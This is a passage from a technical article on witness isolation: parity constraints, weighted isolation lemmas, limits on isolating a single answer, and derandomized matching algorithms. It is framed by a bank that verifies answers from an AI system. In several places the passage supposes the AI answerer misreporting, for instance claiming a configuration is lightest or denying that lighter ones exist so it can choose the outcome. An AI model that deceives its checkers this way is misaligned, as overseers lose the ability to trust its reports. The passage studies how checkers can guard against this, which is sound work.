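The terms for the two matchings of weight 15 cancel, which doesn't affect the result. The 2^6 term can't be cancelled, because all the other terms are multiples of 2^7. The determinant is 64 times the odd number 260,865, so the largest power of 2 that divides it is 2^6. The lightest matching must therefore weigh 6.

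Each processor can now decide whether its own pair belongs to the lightest matching. It deletes the pair's row and column, takes the determinant of the remaining table, and multiplies by 2^w, where w is the pair's weight. Apart from a possible change of sign, the result is the sum of the terms for all matchings that use the pair. The pair belongs to the lightest matching exactly when this result, divided by 2^6, is odd. For worker 1 and job 1, the result is 2^2 × (2^4 − 2^13) = −64 × 511. Since 511 is odd, the pair belongs to the matching. For worker 1 and job 2, the result is 2^7 × (2^7 − 2^17) = −64 × 261,888. Since 261,888 is even, the pair does not belong. A single matrix inversion gives all the smaller determinants at once, which is why the 1987 paper is titled "Matching Is as Easy as Matrix Inversion".

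The weights have to be small for this to work. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would give every set a different total without any randomness, but with a hundred pairs the largest entry in the table would have more than 2^99 binary digits. Random weights up to 2m keep every entry within 2m + 1 digits. (For matchings between two separate sides, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, have since found a fast parallel algorithm that needs no random choice.)

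### Prices that prove a matching is lightest

A checker who receives the matching of weight 6 can confirm that it is the lightest without looking at the other five. The smallest entries in the three rows are 2, 3 and 1, and every matching takes one entry from each row, so every matching weighs at least 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. To weigh exactly 6, a matching must take the smallest entry in every row. Each row has only one smallest entry, so the checker also knows that no other matching weighs 6.

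In this example the smallest entries of the rows lie in different columns. When two rows have their smallest entry in the same column, the columns need prices too. For example, two workers with the weights (2, 3) and (1, 5) both have their smallest entry under job 1. With row prices of 3 and 2 and column prices of −1 and 0, the sums of row and column price for the four entries are 2, 3, 1 and 2, and none exceeds its entry. The four prices add up to 4, so no matching can weigh less, and the matching 3 + 1 reaches that total. A matching that weighs 4 can use only entries that equal the sum of their two prices, here the 2, the 3 and the 1. Worker 2 has only the 1 among these, which leaves the 3 for worker 1, so the lightest matching is again unique.

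For matchings between two sides, linear programming duality guarantees that such prices exist. With n workers, the checker makes n² comparisons, then quickly searches for a second matching among the entries that equal their prices.

Other problems have similar proofs. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all towns without a loop. It is the unique lightest spanning tree if every unused link is heavier than each link on the tree's route between the same two towns. For shortest paths, the checker can ask for every town's distance from the start and test that no road gives a shorter route. If only one road into each town achieves the town's listed distance, the shortest routes are unique. Vijaykumar describes a procedure for this problem that uses very little memory and rejects any network with two equally short routes from the start to the same town.

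Proofs are available for all three problems, but a checker needs them least there because it could use an efficient algorithm to find the lightest answer without an answerer.

### When nobody can prove which answer is lightest

Suppose the AI system sends the bank a valid configuration that weighs 180,000 and describes it as the lightest. The engineers can add up the weights, but they also need to know that every other valid configuration weighs more. Such statements have no known short proofs in general when the question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

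This is the main disadvantage of weights compared with parity constraints. A checker can quickly test any submitted string against twenty-one parity constraints, so the answerer has to submit a survivor, though the checker may not know whether others exist. With weights and no proof, the answerer can submit any of the million configurations and claim it is the lightest. The 99 percent guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help a checker that can't tell whether the claim is true.

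One remedy is for the checker to guess the lowest total weight. It draws a random number r and requires a valid configuration that weighs exactly r. A few extra gates in the circuit can add up the weights, so this condition is easy to test. If the lightest valid configuration is unique and r equals its weight, only that configuration qualifies. The checker has to make the guess itself because an answerer asked for the lowest total could give the weight of any valid configuration.

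A random guess at r is usually wrong. With weights from 1 to 2n, the lightest answer is unique in at least half of all draws, but its total can be as large as 2n², so a random r matches it only about once in 2n² tries. The probability that the lightest answer is unique and r matches its total is therefore about 1/(4n²), which for the bank is one draw in 40,000. If r is too low, no configuration qualifies, and if it is too high, thousands may share that total and the answerer can choose among them.

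Larger weights make ties rarer but spread the totals over a wider range, so they don't help. Smaller weights help a little. Under Faber and Harris's bound, weights from 1 to about 63 are best for the bank and give each draw at least about a 1 in 15,500 chance of success. That chance still shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

The same loss appears when the lemma is used to prove the Valiant–Vazirani theorem, as it was in the 1987 paper. *Toda's theorem* (Ta-Shma and Doron, 2017) gives a version for cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Suppose the largest cliques in a network of n points have k members. The reduction gives each point v a random weight w(v) from 1 to 2n and replaces it with a cluster of 2nk + w(v) points, all linked to each other. If two original points were linked, the reduction links every point in one cluster to every point in the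 other. A clique of k points with total weight W becomes a clique of 2nk² + W points, so searching for a clique of size 2nk² + r amounts to searching the original network for a k-point clique with total weight r.

This version uses the heaviest clique because, if it used a lighter one, the clusters of a heavier clique would contain many smaller cliques of the required size. The heaviest clique is unique with probability at least 1/2 and weighs at most 2nk, so a random r succeeds with probability at least 1/(4nk). Vijaykumar gives the weaker bound of 1/(4n²), which allows for k as large as n.

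Parity constraints do better on such questions because the checker has only about n possible numbers of constraints to guess from, compared with about n² possible total weights. When the checker picks the number of constraints at random, they isolate one of the bank's configurations with probability at least 1/533.

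## Can the chance of isolating one answer be raised?

If a bank doesn't know how many configurations are valid, each draw of parity constraints has at least a 1 in 533 chance of isolating one. Another kind of constraint might raise that chance, but none can guarantee more than about 1 in 68 if the bank draws the constraints without looking at its rules. This limit follows from a theorem of Dell and colleagues, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. A procedure that uses the rules might do better in principle, but if an efficient one did much better, small circuits could solve every problem in NP, which most experts believe is impossible.

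### Constraints drawn without looking at the question

Any conditions, parity or otherwise, define a set D of strings that satisfy them. The checker draws D at random and isolates an answer if D contains exactly one valid answer. To find the limit on the chance of isolation, Dell and colleagues hold D fixed and draw the valid answers at random instead.

Suppose D contains 2^80 of the 2^100 possible strings, as it does with twenty parity constraints, and each string is independently valid with probability K/2^100, so that there are about K valid answers. The expected number of valid answers in D is then μ = K/2^20 and, as with full independence, the chance of exactly one is about μe^(−μ). This chance peaks at 37 percent for K = 2^20, but it is about one in a thousand for K = 2^10 and practically zero for K = 2^25. D therefore works well only when K is within a small factor of 2^20.

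Suppose K is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). For any D, the chances of isolating one answer at these n sizes add up to at most about 1.45, so their average is at most about 1.45/n. The same bound holds for any random way of choosing D. So for each way, there is some set of valid answers for which the chance is at most about 1.45/n, or about one draw in 68 when n = 100. Parity constraints already achieve Ω(1/n), so a better design could gain only a constant factor.

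The same calculation shows that if a checker knows N = K, no D isolates an answer with probability much above 1/e, or 37 percent, unless K is a sizeable fraction of all strings. If the bank knew that N was 2^20, parity constraints would guarantee a 25 percent chance of isolating an answer, and no other blind method could guarantee more than about 37 percent. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing N.

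### Procedures that read the question

A procedure that reads the question could adapt its conditions to it. Dell and colleagues considered all efficient randomized procedures that take a circuit and return one on the same variables that accepts only answers the original accepts. They proved that such a procedure can succeed with probability above 2/3 if and only if NP ⊆ P/poly. The margin above 2/3 may shrink as the circuits get longer, but no faster than one over some polynomial. P/poly is the class of problems that have a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, whether or not those circuits can be found efficiently.

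The easy direction assumes that satisfiability has small circuits. The procedure can then use them to find a valid answer bit by bit and return a circuit that accepts only that answer.

For the converse, it is enough to distinguish formulas with exactly one valid answer from formulas with none, because the Valiant–Vazirani reduction turns the general problem into this one. Let A be a formula whose only valid answer, a, is known, and let B be the formula under test. The test runs the isolating procedure many times on the merged formula "A or B", with the two parts in dictionary order so that the merged formula doesn't show which one is under test. If B has no valid answer, a is the only valid answer to the merged formula, so it survives in more than 2/3 of the runs. If a survives less often, B must have a valid answer.

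The test may miss a formula B that has a valid answer, b, but it then succeeds with the roles reversed. If a and b each survived in more than 2/3 of the runs, both would survive together in more than 1/3 of them, and isolation would fail too often. (If a and b are the same string, checking a against B is enough.) So for any two formulas with one valid answer each, at least one can be used to detect the other.

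So among all such formulas of a given length, some formula detects at least half of the others. We store that formula with its answer, set aside the formulas it detects, and repeat with the rest. There are at most 2^ℓ formulas of ℓ bits, so ℓ + 1 stored formulas are enough. A circuit that contains them and a fixed list of random choices for the isolating procedure can decide any new formula of that length. The proof shows that a suitable collection exists but gives no efficient way to find it, so the conclusion is about P/poly.

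A variant of this proof shows that if a procedure never removes every valid answer, even a success probability of one over a polynomial implies NP ⊆ P/poly. If B had no valid answer, a would survive every run, so a single run that removes a shows that B has a valid answer. A checker who uses isolation must therefore expect some draws to remove every valid answer.

Dell and colleagues also rule out an efficient way to single out the valid answer that comes first in dictionary order, unless P = NP. Given any question, we can put a 0 in front of each of its valid answers and add a string of all ones as an extra valid answer. The extra string comes last, so it is first only if the original question has no valid answer. Testing the extra string once on a circuit that accepts only the first valid answer would therefore show whether the original question has one.

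### Hiding the number of valid answers

The theorem of Dell and colleagues did not cover success probabilities between 1/n and 2/3, and comparing two formulas at a time could not have covered all of them. The proof uses only two properties of the procedure: it usually keeps a lone answer, and it usually removes at least one of a pair. A random filter that keeps each answer with probability 0.618, independently for any two answers, has each property with probability 0.618, but it fails to isolate one answer when there are many.

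In September, Ben Daniel's *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (2026) extended the result to every constant success probability above zero. Even a procedure that succeeds in one run in a thousand, however long the question, would imply the collapse. This holds even if the procedure has to work only when the valid answers form an affine set, which is the set of solutions to a system of linear equations. The equations need not be explicit in the circuit.

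The proof merges a pool of formulas into one question. Each valid answer to the merged question begins with a tag of d bits. Each formula in the pool has its own region, which is an affine set of tags. For every equation that defines a formula's region, the answer contains a block of bits. If the tag satisfies the equation, the block must be all zeros. Otherwise, the block must contain a valid answer to that formula.

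If every formula in the pool has exactly one valid answer, each tag can be completed in exactly one way, so the merged question has 2^d valid answers. If one formula has none, only the tags in its region can be completed. The merged question then has 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(d−1) valid answers, depending on the region. The same rule produces the merged question in every case, so telling how many valid answers it has is as hard as telling whether the formulas are satisfiable.

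The test for one formula assumes that the valid answers to all the others are known. It runs the isolating procedure repeatedly and measures how often exactly one answer with a tag in the formula's region survives. If the formula has no valid answer, all valid answers to the merged question have tags in that region, so this frequency is at least the guaranteed success rate. If all the formulas have valid answers, each run leaves some set T of tags, and the same T is compared with every region. Ben Daniel uses regions of every dimension from 0 to d − 1, with equal weight on each dimension, and proves that for any T, at most a fraction 2/d of the regions contain exactly one tag from T. So if the success rate is above 2/d, the frequency for at least one formula is below the success rate, and the test correctly identifies that formula as having a valid answer. Storing formulas then gives a small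 circuit, as before.

The bound of 2/d comes from starting with all the tags and repeatedly imposing a random linear equation that halves the current region. Once the region contains exactly one member of T, each further step keeps that member with probability 1/2. The expected number of steps at which exactly one remains is therefore less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, while there are d dimensions. As with blind constraints, only a few region sizes can isolate an answer from any one set.

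To rule out a success rate of 1/4, the proof needs d = 9, so the merged questions on which the procedure must succeed have at most 256 valid answers. On these questions, blind parity constraints still isolate one answer with probability at least 1/36 if the checker picks the number of constraints at random from 0 to 8.

If d grows with the length L of the circuit's description, a success rate of 10/log₂ L also implies the collapse. The result concerns very long descriptions, since 10/log₂ L is still about one half at a million bits. The proof cannot handle a much lower rate, because its test lists every tag in a region, and the list becomes too long once d exceeds a multiple of log₂ L.

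### Procedures that output only linear equations

When the procedure must output parity constraints, the survivors in a region are the solutions of a system of linear equations. Gaussian elimination can then test whether there is exactly one without listing the tags, even if the region contains 2^1000 of them. *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (Ben Daniel, October 2026) uses this to prove a much stronger limit. If a procedure reads the circuit, outputs linear equations and succeeds with probability n^(−δ) for some fixed δ below 1, then NP ⊆ P/poly.

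The regions in this proof group the tags by the position of their first 1. For three-bit tags, the regions are the four tags that begin with 1, the pair 010 and 011, the
single tag 001, and the single tag 000. An affine set, which is the solution set of a system of linear equations, can have exactly one tag in at most two of these regions. At each position, the members of the set that are not in an earlier region all have a 0, all have a 1, or are split evenly between the two. So if exactly one member falls in a region, at most one is left for all the later regions. The bound can fail for sets that are not affine, such as 100, 010, 001 and 000, which has one tag in each of the four regions.

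With m regions, the procedure therefore cannot exceed 2/m by much unless NP ⊆ P/poly. This limit is stronger, as a function of the answer length n, when the answers to the merged question can be shorter. If each formula's block is long enough to record the equations of its region directly, n is about m², and the limit is about 2/√n. Ben Daniel shortens the blocks by encoding the equations as the coefficients of a polynomial and storing only its value at the formula's valid answer. This lowers the limit to 2/n^(k/(k+1)) for any fixed whole number k, which gives 2/n^0.99 when k = 99.

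The converse also holds. If satisfiability had small circuits, a procedure could use them to find an answer w and output equations that fix every bit to match w. Efficient procedures of this kind therefore either can isolate an answer with certainty or cannot do so with probability n^(−δ) for any fixed δ below 1. The limit also applies to filters that accept any string satisfying at least one of n^β linear systems, provided β + δ is below 1.

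| Procedure | Best known success | Limit | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws constraints blindly | order of 1/n | order of 1/n, with no assumption | only the constant factor |
| Reads the question and outputs any circuit | order of 1/n | below 10/log n, unless NP ⊆ P/poly | between the order of 1/n and 10/log n |
| Reads the question and outputs linear equations | order of 1/n | below n^(−δ) for every fixed δ < 1, unless NP ⊆ P/poly | slightly above 1/n, for example (log n)²/n |

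### What a checker can still do

All the collapse proofs use merged questions whose number of valid answers, N, depends on whether some formula is satisfiable. They therefore do not rule out a constant chance of isolation for a checker who knows N at least roughly.

A checker who doesn't know N can still produce a list of questions that probably includes one with a single valid answer. But unless NP ⊆ P/poly, no efficient method can give a fixed share of the questions a single valid answer, however long the answers are, so long lists must consist mostly of questions that don't isolate one. If a method could, picking a question from the list at random would isolate an answer with that constant probability.

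A small chance of success is enough to prove that a problem is hard, because a failed draw only wastes time. In *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding*, Kudria and Luo (2026) use random linear constraints to show that finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) is NP-hard under randomized reductions, even when every vector in another direction is longer by a large fixed factor. Their reduction succeeds with probability only one over a polynomial.

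The checker might also replace its question with one on different variables. If an efficient method could translate the new question's single answer back into an answer to the old one, a success rate above 2/3 would again have an unlikely consequence: every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability that a small circuit could check. Dell and colleagues, who show this, know of no such consequence if the answer need not translate back, but then the checker would not get an answer to its own question.

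### An odd number of survivors

Leaving an odd number of valid answers is much easier than leaving exactly one. If we toss a coin for every possible string and keep the strings that come up heads, the chance that an odd number of valid answers survive is exactly 1/2, because whatever the other coins show, the coin for the last valid answer determines whether the number is odd. This takes 2^n coins, but Naik, Regan and Sivakumar found compact constraints in 1995 that bring the chance as close to 1/2 as desired, and Gupta reached 1/2 in 1998.

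Fried and Yaron (2026), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem*, get close to 1/2 another way, by combining several independent draws into one constraint. The number of survivors is then the sum of the numbers each draw would leave on its own. If each draw leaves an odd number with probability p, the sum over l draws is odd with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^l)/2. For p = 1/533, combining 533 draws raises the chance of an odd number to about 43 percent.

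They also prove that blind constraints that only remove answers cannot isolate one answer with probability noticeably above 1/2. One can again fix the set D of strings that pass and vary the set of valid answers. Isolation requires an odd number of valid answers in D, namely one, and for any nonempty D, exactly half of all sets of strings have an odd number of members in D. The empty set has an even number, zero, so excluding it raises the share only slightly above half. For two-bit answers the limit is 8/15, and for longer answers the excess over 1/2 is negligible.

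Dell and colleagues prove that if a procedure that reads the question can leave an odd number of valid answers with probability above 2/3, then NP ⊆ P/poly. Their comparison of two formulas uses only questions with one or two valid answers, so an odd number of remaining answers means exactly one. Constraints that succeed with probability 1/2 are below this limit. The theorem applies to procedures that only remove answers. It doesn't conflict with the nearly certain success of merged formulas described earlier, because merging adds new variables and extra answers.

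Ben Daniel writes that the September results do not settle what happens for success rates between 1/2 and 2/3, but one of the constructions in that paper seems to settle most of it. Take 16 tags and give each of the 120 pairs of tags to a different formula as its region. If one formula has no valid answer, the merged question has exactly two, so an odd number of survivors again means one. If all the formulas have valid answers, any surviving set of tags contains exactly one member of at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 120 pairs, or 53 percent. This share approaches 1/2 as the number of tags grows. Any fixed success rate above 1/2 would therefore imply the collapse for odd counts as well.

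An odd number of surviving answers is useful when the next step only needs to know whether a count is odd or even, as in Toda's theorem. It does little to help a checker limit the answerer's choice. If the bank tossed a coin for every string, about half a million of its configurations would survive. That number would be odd in half of all draws, but the answerer could still submit any of the surviving configurations.

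### Formulas with short clauses and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

k-SAT generalizes 3-SAT to k-CNF formulas, whose clauses each have at most k variables or negated variables. Unique k-SAT is the same problem for formulas with at most one valid answer. The Valiant–Vazirani reduction turns an efficient algorithm for Unique k-SAT into one for k-SAT, but it adds helper variables, which can square the total number of variables. It therefore remained possible that Unique k-SAT took time 2^√n while k-SAT took time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

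In *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT* (2006), Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues avoided the helpers by using parity constraints on only a few positions each. Such a constraint rarely separates two answers that differ in only a few places, so the surviving answers tend to be similar. A second step then fixes a few randomly chosen positions to random values, in the hope of leaving one answer. The chance of success is exponentially small, so the method is useless to a checker, but it is good enough for comparing exponential running times because longer constraints make the loss in the exponent as small as desired. They concluded that, as k grows, the best possible exponents for k-SAT and Unique k-SAT approach the same limit.

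That limit has been known to be zero since October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's algorithm covers k-SAT for every fixed k, and Computational Complexity gives its running time as a polynomial factor times 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))). Unique k-SAT is a special case of k-SAT, so both exponents are zero for every k. The theorem of Calabro and colleagues remains true but is now trivial, because the two quantities it equates are both zero. Their corollary, that fast enough algorithms for Unique 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for k-SAT, is also no longer useful because the conclusion holds anyway.

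The refutation doesn't affect the theorems whose conclusion is NP ⊆ P/poly. The new running time is far above any polynomial, and P versus NP is still unsolved, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes. The refutation does weaken the case against linear-equation procedures whose success rate is only slightly above 1/n. Ben Daniel's October paper uses such procedures to derive circuits larger than polynomial but much smaller than exhaustive search would need. For example, a success rate of (log n)^A/n with A above 1 would give circuits of size 2^(O(v^(1/A))) for polynomial-length 3-CNF formulas with v variables. Any success rate that exceeds (log n)/n by a growing factor would give circuits of size 2^(o(v)).

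Ben Daniel points out that both outcomes contradict the assumption that 3-CNF formulas have no circuits of size 2^(o(v)). This assumption is now known to be false, because an algorithm can be turned into circuits not much larger than its running time. The outcomes therefore no longer lead to this contradiction, but some of their consequences would still be remarkable. With A = 2 and a million variables, ignoring constant factors, the isolating procedure would reduce the exponent from 1,000,000 to 1,000, while OpenAI's formula reduces it only to about 967,000.

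The October paper also derives circuits that decide the satisfiability of general circuits. Their size is 2^(o(v)) times a polynomial in the length of the input circuit's description, where v is the number of answer bits. The new algorithms don't give this, because translating a circuit into a 3-CNF formula adds a variable for every gate, and a long circuit can have far more gates than answer bits. A procedure with success probability well above (log n)/n would therefore still imply a new result about circuits. Ben Daniel obtains no consequence for a success probability of C/n, where C is a fixed constant.

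## Can the constraints be fixed without random choice?

A bank that draws its constraints at random needs random bits that nobody has tampered with, and must stop its own staff from redrawing until they like the result. A fixed public rule, such as a standard set of weights for the 100 settings, avoids both problems, but anyone can work out in advance which answers it favours. No short list of small weights can isolate an answer for every possible set of valid answers. Fixed rules work for matchings and a few other problems, but a computer can solve most of these quickly without an answerer.

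### Why no short list of weightings always works

Doubling weights (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) isolate an answer without randomness, but the bank's largest weight would be 2^99. If no weight exceeds 10,000, the totals lie between 0 and 1,000,000, while there are 2^100 configurations, so many configurations share a total. The weighting fails to isolate an answer if the only valid configurations are two with the same total.

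The bank could instead publish several weightings, in the hope that for any set of valid answers, at least one weighting isolates an answer. Agrawal, Gurjar and Thierauf (2020), in *Impossibility of Derandomizing the Isolation Lemma for all Families*, point out that simple counting doesn't rule this out, because a single weighting can work for a huge number of families. If every setting weighs 1, only the all-zero configuration has weight 0, so this weighting works for every family that contains it, which is half of all families.

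A short list still fails. *Randomness-Optimal Unique Element Isolation with Applications to Perfect Matching and Related Problems* (Chari, Rohatgi and Srinivasan, 1995) gives one proof. Suppose a list of N weightings, with weights up to W, includes one that isolates a set in any given family of subsets of m elements. Start with the family of all 2^m subsets. Remove a set that some weighting on the list isolates, and repeat with the remaining sets until one is left. This takes 2^m − 1 removals.

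For each weighting on the list, note the weight of the lightest remaining set, and add up these N numbers. Each removal raises the sum by at least 1, because it takes away the only lightest set under some weighting. The sum starts at 0 and can never exceed N × m × W, so

N × m × W ≥ 2^m − 1

With weights up to 10,000, the bank would need a list of at least 1.26 × 10^24 weightings. This bound is nearly exact, because Agrawal and colleagues construct a working list whenever N × W is at least 2^(m+1). They give some elements weights that double from one element to the next, and try every possibility for the others.

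Their own proof of the impossibility uses polynomials with one term for each set in a family. From a working list, they derive N(mW + 1) points such that every nonzero polynomial of this kind is nonzero at one or more of them. But such a polynomial has up to 2^m coefficients, so if there were fewer than 2^m points, one could choose coefficients, not all zero, that make it zero at every point.

### How few coin tosses are enough

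A procedure that tosses r coins can produce at most 2^r different weightings. For it to have any chance of success on every family, those weightings must form a working list. For the bank, with weights up to 10,000, r must therefore be at least 81. Drawing the 100 weights independently takes about 1,330 tosses.

A checker who knows that there are few valid answers needs fewer coin tosses. Chari and colleagues prove that if a family has at most Z members, a constant multiple of log Z + log m random bits is enough, and that no scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the bank's million configurations, log₂ Z is about 20 and log₂ m is about 7. If the constant is small, staff could make all the tosses by hand in front of witnesses.

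Real questions also differ from arbitrary families in having short descriptions. Suppose the bank's rules take up 10,000 bits, so there are at most 2^10,000 possible sets of rules. For any satisfiable set, a random weighting with weights from 1 to 200 isolates one configuration with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that 10,020 independent weightings all fail is at most 2^(−10,020). Summed over all possible sets, the chance that the weightings all fail for even one satisfiable set is less than one in a million. So for every satisfiable set of rules of this length, a single list of 10,020 random weightings almost certainly contains at least one that isolates a configuration.

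This shows that short lists exist, but nobody knows how to construct one efficiently without randomness. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether this can be done for families described by polynomial-size circuits. They cite Arvind and Mukhopadhyay's earlier result that such constructions would also prove that certain functions need large circuits, which is one reason to expect the problem to be hard.

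If the checker can list all the valid answers, fixing the constraints without random choice is easy, but also unnecessary, because the checker could pick an answer from the list. Sahu (2026), in *A Deterministic Separation Lemma*, assigns weights one element at a time, each time taking the smallest whole number that cannot cause a tie between any two of the listed sets. With N sets, the weights stay below about m²N².

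### Matchings: removing the short cycles first

In the ring of four people, the two pairings tie when AB − BC + CD − DA = 0, where each pair of letters stands for that pair's weight. In larger networks, any two perfect matchings differ along one or more cycles whose pairs alternate between the two matchings. If both matchings are lightest, the alternating sum of the weights on each of these cycles is zero. Otherwise, replacing one matching's pairs on that cycle with the other's would give a lighter matching. Weights that give every cycle a nonzero alternating sum therefore isolate a matching, but a network can have exponentially many cycles.

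Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf (2016), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching is in quasi-NC*, showed how to handle a few cycles at a time in a bipartite network, where all pairs run between two sides, such as workers and jobs. Their first round deals only with the shortest cycles, giving each a nonzero alternating sum. It starts from the doubling weights, which work for all cycles, and replaces each weight with its remainder after division by a small number j. For any s cycles in a network of n people, some j up to about n²s works. If none did, the product of the s original alternating sums would be a multiple of every number up to about n²s, but it is too small for that.

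The round then keeps only the pairs that belong to some lightest matching. No cycle with a nonzero alternating sum survives. The average of all the lightest matchings gives each remaining pair a positive share, and each person's shares add up to 1. If such a cycle survived, we could add a little to every second share around it and subtract the same amount from the others, choosing the direction that lowers the total weight. In a bipartite network, the result would still be a weighted average of perfect matchings, so at least one of them would weigh less than the lightest matching, which is impossible.

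Once the shortest cycles are gone, there are only polynomially many cycles up to twice as long, so the next round can remove them. The cycle length covered doubles each round. After about log₂ n rounds no cycles are left, so only one matching remains. A network of 1,024 people needs about ten rounds.

The 2016 algorithm has no fast parallel way to compute which pairs survive each round, so it merges the weights from all rounds into one weighting, scaled so that each round only breaks ties left by earlier ones. The merged weights can be as large as n^(O(log n)). For 512 workers and 512 jobs, n is 1,024 and n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while the largest doubling weight is 2^262,143 if all pairs are allowed. The construction depends only on the network's size, so a checker could publish the same list of weightings for all bipartite networks of a given size.

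The averaging step can fail in networks without two sides. Suppose six people stand at the corners of two triangles, and each corner of one triangle is linked to a different corner of the other. Each of these three links weighs 1, and each side of a triangle weighs 0. A lightest matching uses one link and one side of each triangle. The three such matchings together use all the links and sides, so the round removes nothing. But the three links also form a perfect matching, of weight 3, so cycles with a nonzero alternating sum remain. Svensson and Tarnawski overcame this problem in *The Matching Problem in General Graphs is in Quasi-NC* (2017), which gives a parallel algorithm for all networks that takes time of order (log n)³ on n^(O((log n)²)) processors.

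A checker who only wants to prevent redraws could accept some randomness. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Pseudo-Deterministic NC* (Goldwasser and Grossman, 2017) gives a randomized parallel algorithm that returns the same matching for almost all coin tosses. Someone who repeats the draw hoping for a different matching will almost always get the same one.

### The 2026 algorithm

The June 2026 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues puts bipartite matching in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve without random choices in time bounded by a power of log n. To decide whether a perfect matching exists, the algorithm builds a large table of numbers from the network and computes its rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. The rank is full exactly when there is a perfect matching. This test uses no isolating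 weights.

*On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) gives a version of this test that is easier to state. Each worker gets a polynomial divisible by a high power of (X − α), with a different number α for each worker. For each job, the polynomials of the workers who can do it must add up to a polynomial divisible by a high power of (X − β), with a different number β for each job. There is no perfect matching exactly when some choice of polynomials, not all zero, meets these conditions.

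The proof uses Hall's theorem, which guarantees a perfect matching unless some group of workers can do fewer jobs between them than the group has members. If there is such a group, its polynomials have more free coefficients than there are conditions, so a solution exists. If there is no such group, a solution would give a determinant built from the polynomials more zeros than its degree allows, so no solution exists. The conditions are linear equations in the coefficients, so the test is again a rank computation. With n workers, the table has on the order of n³ rows and columns, compared with n⁵ in the main construction of Chatterjee and colleagues.

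To find a matching, Chatterjee and colleagues reuse the rounds of Fenner and colleagues. A weighted form of the rank test gives the lowest total weight of any perfect matching. If lowering one pair's weight by 1 also lowers this total by 1, the pair belongs to a lightest matching. The algorithm can therefore compute which pairs remain after a round. It tests all candidate weightings at once and keeps one that leaves no short cycles. The weights stay small, but they depend on the network, so the algorithm doesn't produce a public list of small weights for all networks.

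The argument used for the bank's rules also shows that such a list exists. There are 2^(n²) possible networks of n workers and n jobs, so there is a list of n² + 1 weightings, with weights from 1 to 2n², in which at least one weighting isolates a matching for each network that has one. For 100 workers, the list has 10,001 weightings.

No NC algorithm is known for non-bipartite networks. However, in *Maximum Matching and Related Problems in Catalytic Logspace*, Chakraborty, Datta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that uses borrowed memory, and no coin tosses, to find a largest possible matching in any network. The algorithm takes weights from the borrowed data but does not isolate a lightest matching.

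Other work on fixed rules has also mostly concerned problems with fast algorithms. Van Melkebeek and Prakriya (2019), in *Derandomizing Isolation in Space-Bounded Settings*, study finding a route through a network of one-way links and a related problem about shallow circuits. Nederlof, Pilipczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Isolation schemes for problems on decomposable graphs*, study NP-hard problems, but on networks that can be split into simple pieces. They give evidence that some randomness is necessary even there. They show that, if a conjecture of theirs is true, the number of random bits needed for the problem of finding the largest set of points with no two linked must grow in proportion to a measure of the network's depth.

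### Satisfiability in general

In 2002 Klivans and van Melkebeek showed, under an unproved assumption, how to turn a formula into a polynomially long list of formulas without random choices. If the original formula is satisfiable, at least one formula on the list has exactly one satisfying assignment, and if it is unsatisfiable, every formula on the list is too. The assumption is that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of size 2^(εn), for some constant ε > 0, even if the circuits contain gates that solve SAT.

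The circuits have SAT gates so that they can check whether a draw of parity constraints isolates an answer. Two SAT questions are enough, one for whether any string survives and one for whether two different strings do. Under the assumption, there is a short list of pseudorandom draws that circuits with SAT gates can't tell apart from truly random ones. Truly random draws sometimes isolate an answer, so some draw on the list must do so too. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the assumption, which already gives the circuits gates that solve SAT.

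The list still doesn't indicate which of its formulas has a single satisfying setting. Ben Daniel's October theorem shows that, unless NP ⊆ P/poly, no efficient procedure can replace the list with one system of linear equations that always isolates an answer.

*Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* (Arvind, Chakraborty and Datta, 2025) gets a single formula without coin tosses or unproved assumptions, but it needs two unusual resources. One is a large borrowed memory whose data the machine must restore at the end. The other is an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers any yes-or-no question in NP in one step. *Bipartite Matching is in Catalytic Logspace* (Agarwala and Mertz, 2025) had already used borrowed memory of this kind to find matchings.

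For the bank's question, the machine would read 100 weights, each at most 10,000, from the borrowed data. It uses the oracle to find the lowest total weight of any valid configuration. For each setting, it then checks whether the setting is on in one lightest configuration and off in another. If this is true of no setting, the lightest configuration is unique, and the machine outputs the original question with the added condition that the total weight must equal this minimum.

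If a setting gets two yeses, the machine replaces that setting's 14-bit weight with the setting's 7-bit number, which frees 7 bits. It can recalculate the weight later. After 15 failed weightings, the machine has 105 free bits, enough to count through all 2^100 configurations, and further failures free the space it needs to test each one.

The machine rarely has to count through 2^100 configurations, which would take far too long. Arvind and colleagues prove that its average running time is polynomial if the borrowed data are random. The machine must be able to restore whatever data it started with, so runs with different starting data can hardly ever pass through the same state. Because the number of states is limited, so is the average length of a run. The choice of answer still depends on the borrowed data, which are not part of the question, so anyone who can write to that memory beforehand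 can influence which configuration the machine selects.

A checker with an NP oracle could find a valid configuration bit by bit, so it wouldn't need an answerer. If the AI system answers the questions instead of an oracle, it can deny that any valid configuration weighs less than 180,000. The checker can't test a "no", so it would accept 180,000 as the minimum. The AI system could then submit any valid configuration with that total weight.

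### When the answerer can shape the question

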